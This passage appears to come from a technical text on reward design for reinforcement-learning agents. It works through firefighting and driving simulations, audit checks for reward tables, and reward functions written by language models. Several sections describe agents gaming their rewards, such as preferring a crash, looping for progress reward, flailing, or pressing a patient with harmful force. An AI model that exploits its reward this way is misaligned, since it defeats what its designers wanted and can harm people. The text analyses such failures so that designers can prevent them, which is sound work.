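
The −1 penalty for burning becomes important if the flames can move unpredictably. Suppose a road passes close to the fire, and a safe detour crosses 20 squares of vegetation. The detour returns 10 − 2 = 8, while the road returns 10 if the agent gets through and −1 if it burns. By the risk formula given earlier for a gamble and a safe alternative, the two routes tie when the risk of burning is (10 − 8)/(10 + 1), or 18 percent, so an agent would accept almost that much risk to avoid trampling 20 squares of plants. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the designer would have to raise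 the penalty from 1 to 190.

Map size also affects which behaviour scores best. If the route to the goal crosses more than 110 squares of vegetation, the trip returns less than −1, and the agent scores better by walking into a nearby fire than by reaching the goal. An agent that starts on a road could do better still by staying there, for a return of 0. *A Model-Driven Approach* uses the forest to illustrate curriculum learning, in which an agent practises on easy versions of a task before harder ones. A designer who makes the harder versions much larger would also have to adjust the rewards.

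Shen and Curtis also tried to give one part of the forest priority by weighting each burning square α inside a protected zone and 1 − α outside it. They set α to 1 to exaggerate the effect, so the agent gains nothing by saving the rest of the forest, even when the zone is safe. Fire in the zone is still not a hard constraint, since the agent would let one protected square burn to save two other protected squares.

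To put the zone first and the forest second, a designer would need to set α slightly below 1. With a single protected square on the 20 × 20 map, α has to be above 0.9975 for fire in that square to outweigh fire in the other 399 in one step. Over a 100-step episode, one step of fire in the protected square may have to outweigh all 399 other squares burning for 100 steps, a ratio of 39,900 to 1, which requires an α above about 0.999975.

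The Burning Warehouse has the clearest order of priorities. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) used the same task under the name Emergency and trained the agent by comparing pairs of episodes. The simulated judge always preferred the episode with more people saved, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The judge's preferences were therefore lexicographic, but the agent learned a weighted sum.

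A weighted sum can reproduce the order here because people come in whole numbers and the episode is short. Time at the extinguisher can earn at most 75 steps × 0.1 = 7.5, so if each person saved is worth more than 7.5, it can't make up for saving one person fewer. In an episode of 750 steps, each person would have to be worth more than 75.

This guarantee is weaker when a rescue might fail. If an attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, a value of 8 per person makes it worth 0.4 on average. The agent would instead spend five steps at the extinguisher, which are worth 0.5, although someone who put people strictly first would want it to attempt the rescue.

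### Outcomes without a number

In the Firefighting Graph, a burning house adds no penalty at any step when no firefighter is there. Suppose one firefighter is responsible for two houses, one with a fire at level 2 and the other not burning. If the penalty is the fire level at the start of each step, fighting the fire brings penalties of 2 and then 1, or 3 in total. Standing at the other house brings no penalty as long as that house doesn't catch fire. An agent that maximises its return would therefore leave the fire alone.

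The reward can also discourage teamwork. Two firefighters at the same house put out a level 2 fire in one step, but each loses 2, so the team loses 4. If one works alone while the other waits at a house without a fire, the job takes two steps, but the team loses only 3. cognac-marl describes the agents as fully cooperative, but adding up their rewards doesn't remove this incentive to work alone. A designer could fix both problems by penalizing the team for the fire level of every house, whether or not anyone is there. The team would then lose 2 at every step it ignored the level 2 fire, and putting the fire out quickly would be best.

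The Burning Forest penalizes the agent for stepping on plants, to reflect damage to the forest, but there is no penalty when the forest burns. Time spent on the roads doesn't reduce the agent's return unless the designer uses a discount factor. Without one, an agent could wait there while the fire burned and get the same reward of 10 for arriving late.

In Firehose, the reward includes no penalty for clearing trees. A flat penalty per square would change little, because the agent has to clear a square at every step. The reward has no higher penalty for clearing old woodland than for clearing grass, so the agent chooses between them only by how well clearing each stops the fire. Shen and Curtis mention the human deaths in Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires as a reason for their work, but their reward has no term for people. Someone who wanted the agent to protect a town would have to mark it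 as a priority zone.

FireCommander penalizes a fire on a road no more than a fire in a field, even if the road is the only way out of a village. Its drones can't be destroyed, so the game has no penalty for losing a responder. The Burning Warehouse has no such penalty either, since nothing in its published description can harm the agent. In the Burning Forest, an agent that is destroyed receives the same penalty as for trampling ten squares of vegetation, and it also loses any reward it could still have earned.

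### Scores for players and competing teams

FireCommander also grades people who play the game. The final score is the sum of three percentages, minus three times a penalty ratio:

- perception: the share of all fires that the player found
- action: the share of the found fires that the player put out
- protection: the share of sites that never caught fire

The first two scores, perception and action, can conflict. Suppose there are 100 fires and the player can put out 25 of them. A player who finds only those 25 scores 25 for perception and 100 for action, a total of 125. A player who finds 50 scores 50 for each, which lowers the total to 100. Finding all 100 brings it back to 125. An agent trained on this score could learn to stop looking for fires once it had found as many as it could put out, whereas a human player would probably keep looking.

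The penalty ratio divides the penalties for active fires by an expected total, which grows roughly with the square of the game's length. In a 100-step game that starts with ten fires, the expected total is 5,050. A fire that burns in a hospital throughout the game adds 200 to the penalties, which lowers the final score by about 12 points. In a 300-step game, it lowers the score by only 4 points, although the hospital burns for three times as long. The first spark also reduces the protection score by a share that is the same for a hospital as for a house.

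RoboCup Rescue combines lives and buildings in one formula. Teams program fire brigades, police and ambulances to respond to an earthquake in a simulated city. In the 2005 rules, RoboCup (2005) gave the score at the end of the 300 steps as

V = (P + S/S₀) × √(B/B₀)

P is the number of agents still alive, including rescuers and civilians. S is their total remaining health, B is the building area still standing, and S₀ and B₀ are the starting values of S and B. Because the formula multiplies lives by buildings, the number of lives that offsets a given loss of building area changes during the disaster. The next table assumes 100 people at the start and full health for all survivors.

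| Situation before the death | Building area that offsets one death, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|
| Nobody dead, all buildings intact | 2.0% |
| Nobody dead, three quarters of the area destroyed | 0.5% |
| Half the people dead, all buildings intact | 4.0% |

For example, a first death lowers the left-hand factor by 1 percent, from 101 to 99.99. Losing 1.99 percent of the building area lowers the square root by 1 percent as well.

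The scores are stranger in extreme cases. A team that saves all 100 people but only 4 percent of the building area scores 101 × 0.2 = 20.2, the same as a team that saves every building but loses 80 people. If no building survives, the score is 0 even if everyone does. The formula may still rank similar teams sensibly, since teams in the same city are unlikely to differ this much, but it would be a poor guide for an agent choosing between evacuating a district and defending its buildings.

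Injuries count for very little. The health term cannot exceed 1, so if all 100 people lose half their health, the left-hand factor falls by 0.5, about half as much as for one death. Water damage counts for more. A building that a fire brigade has soaked in advance counts as one-third destroyed, so soaking three equal buildings to save a fourth gains nothing, because the equivalent of one building's area is lost either way.

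This formula counts a rescuer's life the same as a civilian's and adds no extra penalty for sending the rescuer into danger. For an earlier competition, RoboCup (2002) first defined P as the number of living civilians, then corrected it to the number of living agents about two weeks before the event. Under the first definition, a rescuer's death would have lowered the score only through a small drop in the health term and the loss of any further work the rescuer could have done.

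Later rules changed how the scores were used. RoboCup (2010) listed eight factors, including civilians saved, injuries and distance travelled, but left the formula to be announced later. The list shows what mattered to the organisers, but not how much of one factor was worth giving up for another. *RoboCup Rescue Agent Simulation League 2018 Competition Rules* (Nardin, Modaresi and colleagues, 2018) converted the scores in each scenario into points before adding them up, and counted each team's talk about its strategy as an additional scenario.

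Such a conversion can change which team ranks first, as the results from RoboCup (2025) show. On the first preliminary day, the team AIT-Rescue had a total score of 692 over five maps and Timrad had 664, but Timrad ranked first with 29 points to 28. AIT-Rescue's lead of 40 on the New York map and Timrad's lead of 2 on a smaller-scoring map were each worth one point. This is a reasonable way to stop one large map from deciding a competition, but in training it would teach an agent to value a small improvement in one city as much as a large one in another.

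### What trained agents did

In the Burning Warehouse, Peschl trained agents on a weighted sum, with weight λ on the extinguisher reward and 1 − λ on the inferred reward for saving people. When λ was about 0.2, the agent reliably saved all six workers and spent the remaining time at the extinguisher. At 0.15 or below it spent much less time there, and at 0.25 or above it no longer saved everyone.

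With the original reward of 1 per worker, a λ of 0.25 would have made each worker worth 30 steps at the extinguisher, three times as many as any rescue needs. The inferred reward was probably on a different scale, so the weights did not set the trade-off they appeared to. Peschl warns that even a slight change in the recordings can change this scale, and the designer then has to search for λ again.

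Peschl and colleagues avoided the search by letting the agent query a judge about which of two episodes was better. After 10 queries, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have. After 25, its behaviour closely matched the judge's priorities. The judge was a program that never made a mistake, and the agent might need more queries with human judges.

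When the fire always started in the same place, the Firehose agents cleared barriers around it and beat the hand-written rules that Shen and Curtis used for comparison. When the agents had a priority zone, they built a wall around it, though Shen and Curtis judged this only by watching the agents.

Random starting points were harder. On the 20 × 20 map, clearing squares at random gave an average return of −82.2. A simple rule of always clearing the burning square farthest from where the fire began gave −20.4. After 5 million training steps, the agent averaged −36.7. These returns correspond to about 1,470 square-steps of fire for the agent and 820 for the rule.

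Shen and Curtis tried to help the agent with a shaping reward, a small penalty for clearing squares more than two units from any fire. At most, this penalty equaled the one for seven burning squares in one step. The average return improved only to −34.7, a change well within the margin of error, and they found it difficult to write a better reward than the simple one.

After 20 million training steps, the agent nearly matched the simple rule on average. It contained the fire more often and had the best result on 46.8 percent of 1,000 starting points, compared with 36 percent for the rule. But when it failed to contain a fire, its losses were much larger. A fire service that looked only at how often each method did best would choose the agent, despite its slightly worse average.

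## Checking a reward table before trusting it

The odd exchange rates in those emergency simulations could be found with arithmetic, before training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of arithmetic into eight checks. They tried the checks on reward functions from 19 publications about self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers who designed the rewards.

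A designer can work through the checks in this order:

1. Rank pairs of episodes by hand and compare the ranking with the returns.
2. Calculate how much risk of disaster the rewards accept.
3. Look for loopholes, missing objectives and outcomes that count twice.
4. Separate the rewards for what is wanted from the rewards that only speed up learning.
5. Compare the formulas with their written description.
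6. Train an agent and watch what it does.

Only the last step needs a trained agent.

### Ranking episodes by hand

People find it hard to score episodes consistently, but they can often say at once which of two episodes is better. The designer picks pairs that everyone concerned would rank the same way and calculates the return for each episode. If the worse episode has the higher return, the rewards are wrong, and the stronger the agreement, the more serious the error.

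Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Few people would dispute that staying parked is better. Nine of the ten reward functions came with enough detail to estimate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the reward for half the journey exceeds the penalty for the collision, or when a parked car loses reward at every step.

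The firefighter table fails a similar test. In the original simulation, a firefighter who follows the careful protocol assesses the scene, puts out the fire and brings out all four people unharmed. This scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. A firefighter who makes three unprepared rescues, collapses on the third and leaves one person inside scores 0.06 and 0.36. The incomplete rescue has three times the proximity score of the complete one, and its weighted sum is also higher whenever professionalism has a weight below about 0.24.

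An agent that finds the best policy still never collapses, because other plans score higher than both. But people also use these scores to grade episodes. In the training version by Osman and colleagues, which has harsher injuries and no override, an unprepared trainee collapses on the second rescue. The next table compares that trainee with one who prepares fully, puts out the fire and rescues everyone.

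| Episode in the training version | People brought out | Proximity, discounted at γ = 0.7 | Proximity, average per step | Proximity, plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unprepared rescues, ending in collapse | 2 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Full preparation, fire out, four rescues | 4 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

The discounted scores include the factor 1 − γ. The trainee who collapsed gets the better proximity score under both definitions that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published, and only the plain sum ranks the two episodes correctly.

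Knox and colleagues calculated their returns without discounting, which is generally considered correct for tasks that end. Most of the driving researchers discounted rewards only because it helps the algorithm learn. In the firefighter simulation, the discount factor is part of what defines a good protocol, so a designer should run the comparison both with the agent's discount factor and without discounting.

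### Scoring the agreement

After ranking many pairs, a designer may want one number that says how well the rewards match. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (a trajectory is the record of an episode). It is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

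P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the ranking by return, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

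An officer who puts safety first and speed second would rank four episodes from the original fire from best to worst as follows: the six-action plan that hurts nobody, the careful eight-action protocol, the seven-action plan that injures the firefighter twice, and the three rescues that end in collapse. This ranking covers six pairs of episodes.

| Weight on professionalism | Order by return, best first | Pairs in agreement | Coefficient |
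|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seven-action, six-action, collapse, eight-action | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Seven-action, six-action, eight-action, collapse | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | Six-action, seven-action, eight-action, collapse | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | Six-action, eight-action, seven-action, collapse | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Eight-action, six-action, seven-action, collapse | 5 | 0.67 |

The officer's ranking limits the weight on professionalism to between about 0.64 and 0.72, even though the officer never had to say how much professionalism is worth. Ranking more episodes would narrow this range or show that no weight fits.

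This measure requires only a person's rankings, while other ways of measuring a reward function's quality often require the correct reward function for comparison, which a designer doesn't have. Its value also stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between ready-made reward functions for a small simulated world in which an agent gets hungry and thirsty. With the coefficient, their success rate at picking a reward function that trained a good agent rose by 41 percent. Their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 11 preferred having the coefficient.

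Choosing between finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. The participants watched 15 of these pairs. After each change of weights, all the participants saw the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

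Agents trained with those six participants' final weights landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Most surprisingly, the control group could have worked out the agreement by hand from the returns they had. A single score that rises or falls after each change was apparently much easier to use than a list of returns.

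The coefficient didn't save participants much work. Those who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In three standard tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained with the usual method, and in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* they captured different driving styles more clearly.

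### How much risk the rewards accept

Two of the nine driving rewards passed the crash test, but in that test the crash is guaranteed to happen. The next check uses the indifference point, the risk of disaster at which a gamble stops being worthwhile.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which ranks the outcomes correctly. But a drive with a 10 percent chance of a crash returns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than staying parked. An agent that maximizes average return would therefore drive whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

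Knox and colleagues converted such probabilities into kilometres per crash, which people can compare with real driving. At one crash in six, a car on a 10 km route completes five trips for every one that ends halfway, which makes 55 km per crash. They then compared the nine reward functions with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. None of the nine required safer driving than that teenager's. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

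Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can stop a car from learning, because a beginner crashes so often that it does best by not moving, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward. Whether the penalty has this effect depends on how well the agent currently drives, while the reward should describe the task, which stays the same as the agent improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. The designer has to check the final penalty, because the small one is only a temporary training aid.

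This answer seems right about what to audit, but the result is less certain, because large penalties can make learning noisy even when an agent keeps moving. None of the driving papers had to show that a car could learn under a penalty that met human standards.

The original fire simulation has no randomness, so its designer has to imagine some. Suppose that unprepared rescues in a Moderate fire were only risky. With some probability the third rescue incapacitates the firefighter, and otherwise all four succeed without injury. The safe alternative is to contain the fire once and then make the same four rescues. Using the published scores at γ = 0.7, an agent that counted only proximity would accept up to a 42 percent chance of incapacitation to avoid that one step of delay. With a weight of 0.3 on professionalism, it would accept up to 17 percent. With equal weights it would refuse the gamble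 at any probability, but because rescues score lower on professionalism in a bigger fire, and hardly because of the danger to the firefighter.

### Loopholes, omissions and double counting

A loophole is a way to earn reward that defeats the purpose of the reward. A common example is an agent that is rewarded for progress and drives in circles to keep collecting reward, without reaching its goal. Small loopholes are harder to notice. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with undesirable behaviour, writing a version without it that changes as little else as possible, and comparing the two returns. If the undesirable version has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. In the fire simulation, this test would catch the extra containment step near the end of the seven-action plan, which delays putting out the fire only to earn more proximity reward.

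Missing objectives are easy to overlook because nothing in the table refers to them. If a driving reward counts progress but not comfort, the agent has no reason to avoid throwing its passengers about. Before rereading the table, it helps to list everyone the agent's actions affect and what could happen to each of them. For a car, the list from Knox and colleagues includes pedestrians, nearby residents and the government that maintains the roads. For the fire, such a list would have included a firefighter who is hurt but not incapacitated, a case that has no row in the table.

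Objectives can also overlap. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. The designer can't just delete one penalty, because collisions also hurt people and repairs also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, then removing the repairs part. In the firefighter table, the proximity column counts delay twice, once through the deductions for preparing and once through the discount factor.

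### Rewards that are only hints

Standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want to happen, not how they think the agent should achieve it. Of the 19 driving publications, 13 clearly also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely. None of the eight separated these shaping rewards from the true ones, and only two acknowledged using them.

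There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its *potential*, that says how promising the state is, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. The potential of a terminal state is 0. Over an episode the added terms cancel out except for −Φ(starting state). Every episode that begins in the same state therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

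For example, a designer could give every state with ready equipment a potential of 0.5 and every other state 0. At γ = 0.7, preparing the equipment earns an extra 0.35. Each later step then costs 0.15, and the step that ends the episode costs 0.5. If the episode ends three steps after the preparation, the total is

0.35 − 0.105 − 0.0735 − 0.1715 = 0

The agent gets an early reward for preparing, but it gains nothing overall unless the preparation is useful. Muslimani and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping also leaves their coefficient unchanged if the compared episodes have the same distribution of starting states.

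The firefighter table's 0.5 for preparing equipment is different because the agent keeps it. That is correct if the brigade wants preparation for its own sake, as part of professionalism. If the brigade wants preparation only because it keeps people safe, the 0.5 is a hint that can change which plan is best. The designer has to decide this for each row, and it helps to ask whether the brigade would still want the action if it didn't affect the outcome.

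### Comparing the formulas with the words

Only one of the ten driving publications fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues treat such gaps as a warning, since writing out these details often helps a designer notice mistakes in them. The firefighter papers are much more complete, so readers can find their mistakes.

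One of these mistakes is the visibility term in the professionalism formula for rescues, 1 − 0.2f − 0.1v. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues meant it to lower the score when visibility is poor, but their worked example subtracts the 0.1 when visibility is good, so each rescue scores 0.9 after the fire is out. The error carries into the published total of 2.77, which would have been 2.83 if those rescues had scored 1.0. Applied this way, the formula would give the full 1.0 to a rescue with no fire and poor visibility.

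The error has spread to the 1,200-state version by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. There, updating knowledge sets the knowledge variable to 1, and the reward for a rescue subtracts 0.1 times that variable, so updating knowledge lowers the reward by 0.1. Osman and colleagues describe the scores in words and give the intended version, in which a rescue with no fire and good knowledge earns the full 1. Anyone who reuses the table should check which version the linked code follows.

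Tests against the table can't reveal this kind of mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues inferred rewards from comparisons between episodes, but rewards that matched the table perfectly would have included its faulty term.

A tenth of a point can matter because some of the plans have close scores. The next table shows their scores with equal weights, as published and with the visibility term corrected.

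| Plan | Injuries | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate two, contain, evacuate two, contain, suppress aggressively | 2 | 0.610 | 0.576 |
| Contain, suppress aggressively, evacuate four | 0 | 0.606 | 0.588 |
| Assess, contain three times, evacuate four | 0 | 0.478 | 0.487 |
| Contain, evacuate four, contain twice | 0 | 0.618 | 0.592 |

Among the first three plans, compared earlier, the correction moves the six-action plan ahead of the one with two injuries. The fourth plan beats all three under either formula, and it hurts nobody because rescues are safe once the fire is below Moderate. The fourth plan is easy to miss by hand, which is a good reason to let an algorithm search for the best plan before drawing conclusions about a weight.

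A designer who had already tuned the weight would also have to choose it again after correcting the visibility term. At a weight of 0.7, the published table ranks all six pairs as the officer does. With the correction, the careful protocol moves above the six-action plan, and the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.67.

The inconsistent numbering of the fire levels affects the scores. A rescue in a Moderate fire scores 0.4 if Moderate is level 3, as in the original example, but 0.6 if it is level 2, as in the training version. In that version, Severe would be level 4. But Osman and colleagues write that a rescue in a Severe fire with poor knowledge should score 0, and the original formula gives 0 only if Severe is level 5. Printing each level's number next to its name would have prevented the confusion.

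The score of −1 has several meanings in the original table. Of the 1,440 state-action pairs, 489 score −1 on both values, and only 60 of those end with an incapacitated firefighter. The rest are pointless actions such as preparing equipment that is ready. A designer who sees −1 in a training log therefore can't tell whether the firefighter collapsed or checked the floor plan twice. Recording each collapse as a separate event solves this without changing any reward.

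### Training, watching and the temptation to tune

After these checks, the designer trains an agent and watches its episodes, including the worst ones. Most designers start with this step. Eight of the research groups in the driving survey told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, then repeatedly trained an agent and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent behaved satisfactorily.

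Rewards tuned on trial agents can end up fitting only one algorithm and one length of training. Designers often train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so it may learn behaviour that never appeared in the trials. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the rewards suit the algorithm that the designer tuned them on.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts design reward functions. They confirmed in computer experiments that a reward function can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, and they observed experts overfitting rewards in this way. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state separately, although an agent maximises the total reward over an episode. Even in a small world with only four weights to set, the experts found the task surprisingly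 difficult.

The firefighter table shows how judging one row at a time can go wrong. Giving a rescue 1 point for proximity is reasonable, and so is deducting half a point for a delay. But when these values are combined with the discount factor, a trainee who collapses scores higher than one who saves everybody.

Knox and colleagues accept some reward changes made after watching an agent. A designer may tune shaping rewards freely, because they are part of the training method, but should change the true reward only after learning something about the task from the agent's behaviour. For example, a brigade might notice the two injuries in the seven-action plan, realise that health is part of the task, and add an objective for it. Lowering the penalty for a collapse because the agent has stopped moving would not be justified, since that changes the task to suit the agent.

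### When language models write the rewards

Language models now do much of this tuning. A model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent with each function, keeps the best function and gives the model feedback for the next round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 such methods into a common framework.

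In one round of a method called Eureka, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the system's checks, but the agents they produced ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded 89 percent of the time. Some methods try to catch bad candidates before training. One of them, CARD, checks whether a new reward function ranks earlier successful episodes above failed ones, which is an automatic version of ranking pairs by hand.

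The researchers compared six published methods and tested 30 design choices. Only four choices clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the model. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which had better benchmark scores than the earlier ones.

The researchers then checked whether agents with high scores behaved well. Two of them watched video clips and rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. In the tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the *reference reward*, the hand-designed reward that comes with the simulator. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the humanoids flailed wildly.

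The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but the researchers also tested two simple policies they wrote by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the reference reward as the trained policies. So the problem is at least partly in the reference rewards, which people wrote, and not only in what the language models made of them.

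In another simulation, a care robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward in the same simulator, meant to reflect the patient's preferences. The simulator therefore had the information needed to catch the problem, but the score used to judge success didn't include it.

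Watching the robot might not have helped, because force is hard to see. Raters' judgments of whether a task was complete correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 for the care robot and 0.26 for the humanoid. Models that score video have the same difficulty, and one scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result. A designer inspecting a trained agent should therefore log the physical quantities related to harm, such as force, speed and distance to people, and check them alongside the video.

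### Nearly correct rewards and catastrophe

A reward table can do well on every check and still make a catastrophe the best available outcome. Suppose it agrees with an expert on 147 of 148 pairs of episodes, which gives a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.986. If the one disagreement is between the best safe episode and a disaster, and the disaster has the highest return of all, an agent that maximises its return will pursue the disaster. The coefficient is still high because it weighs all pairs equally, even though training optimises for the highest return.

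Sampling can easily miss such a pair. If one episode in 10,000 shows the problem, 148 random pairs, or 296 episodes, have only a 3 percent chance of including it. But the agent may run millions of episodes and repeat whatever earned the most. Knox and colleagues make the related point that when an agent strongly optimises a measure that usually goes along with good performance, it may give up much of what the designer wanted for a small gain in that measure.

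Small errors in every row can also add up. If each step's reward is within 0.01 of the right value, the return of a long episode can be off by as much as 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.03 at γ = 0.7 but 1 at γ = 0.99. The errors in two episodes can have opposite signs, so at γ = 0.99 a disaster that should score almost 2 below a safe episode could score above it. A heavy penalty protects against these errors, but it also makes the penalty the number that most needs checking.

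The training version of the fire is nearly correct in this sense. Its proximity scores match the original ones, except that the override is missing. But its injury rules are harsher, and under them the course of action that scores highest on proximity at γ = 0.7 ends in collapse.

Even a correct reward table can lead to bad decisions if the simulation gets the risks wrong. Suppose a collapse carries a penalty of 100 and an unprepared rescue scores 1 point more than a prepared one. If the simulated risk of collapse is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is only 0.1, and the agent goes in unprepared. If the risk in a real building is 2 percent, the expected loss is 2, and going in unprepared is a bad decision. Comparing returns inside the simulation would not reveal this error, so the designer has to check the transition rules against accident records or the judgment of experienced firefighters.

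To find errors in the rewards themselves, a designer can do better than random sampling by searching for the highest-return episode that ends in disaster and comparing it with the best safe episode. This would expose the problem in the training version at once. In a simulation with a few hundred states and no randomness, an exact algorithm can do this for every starting state. In a large simulation, the designer would have to train a second agent that earns the ordinary rewards but counts only episodes that end in disaster. Even if that agent finds no disastrous episode with a higher return than the safe course, one may still exist.
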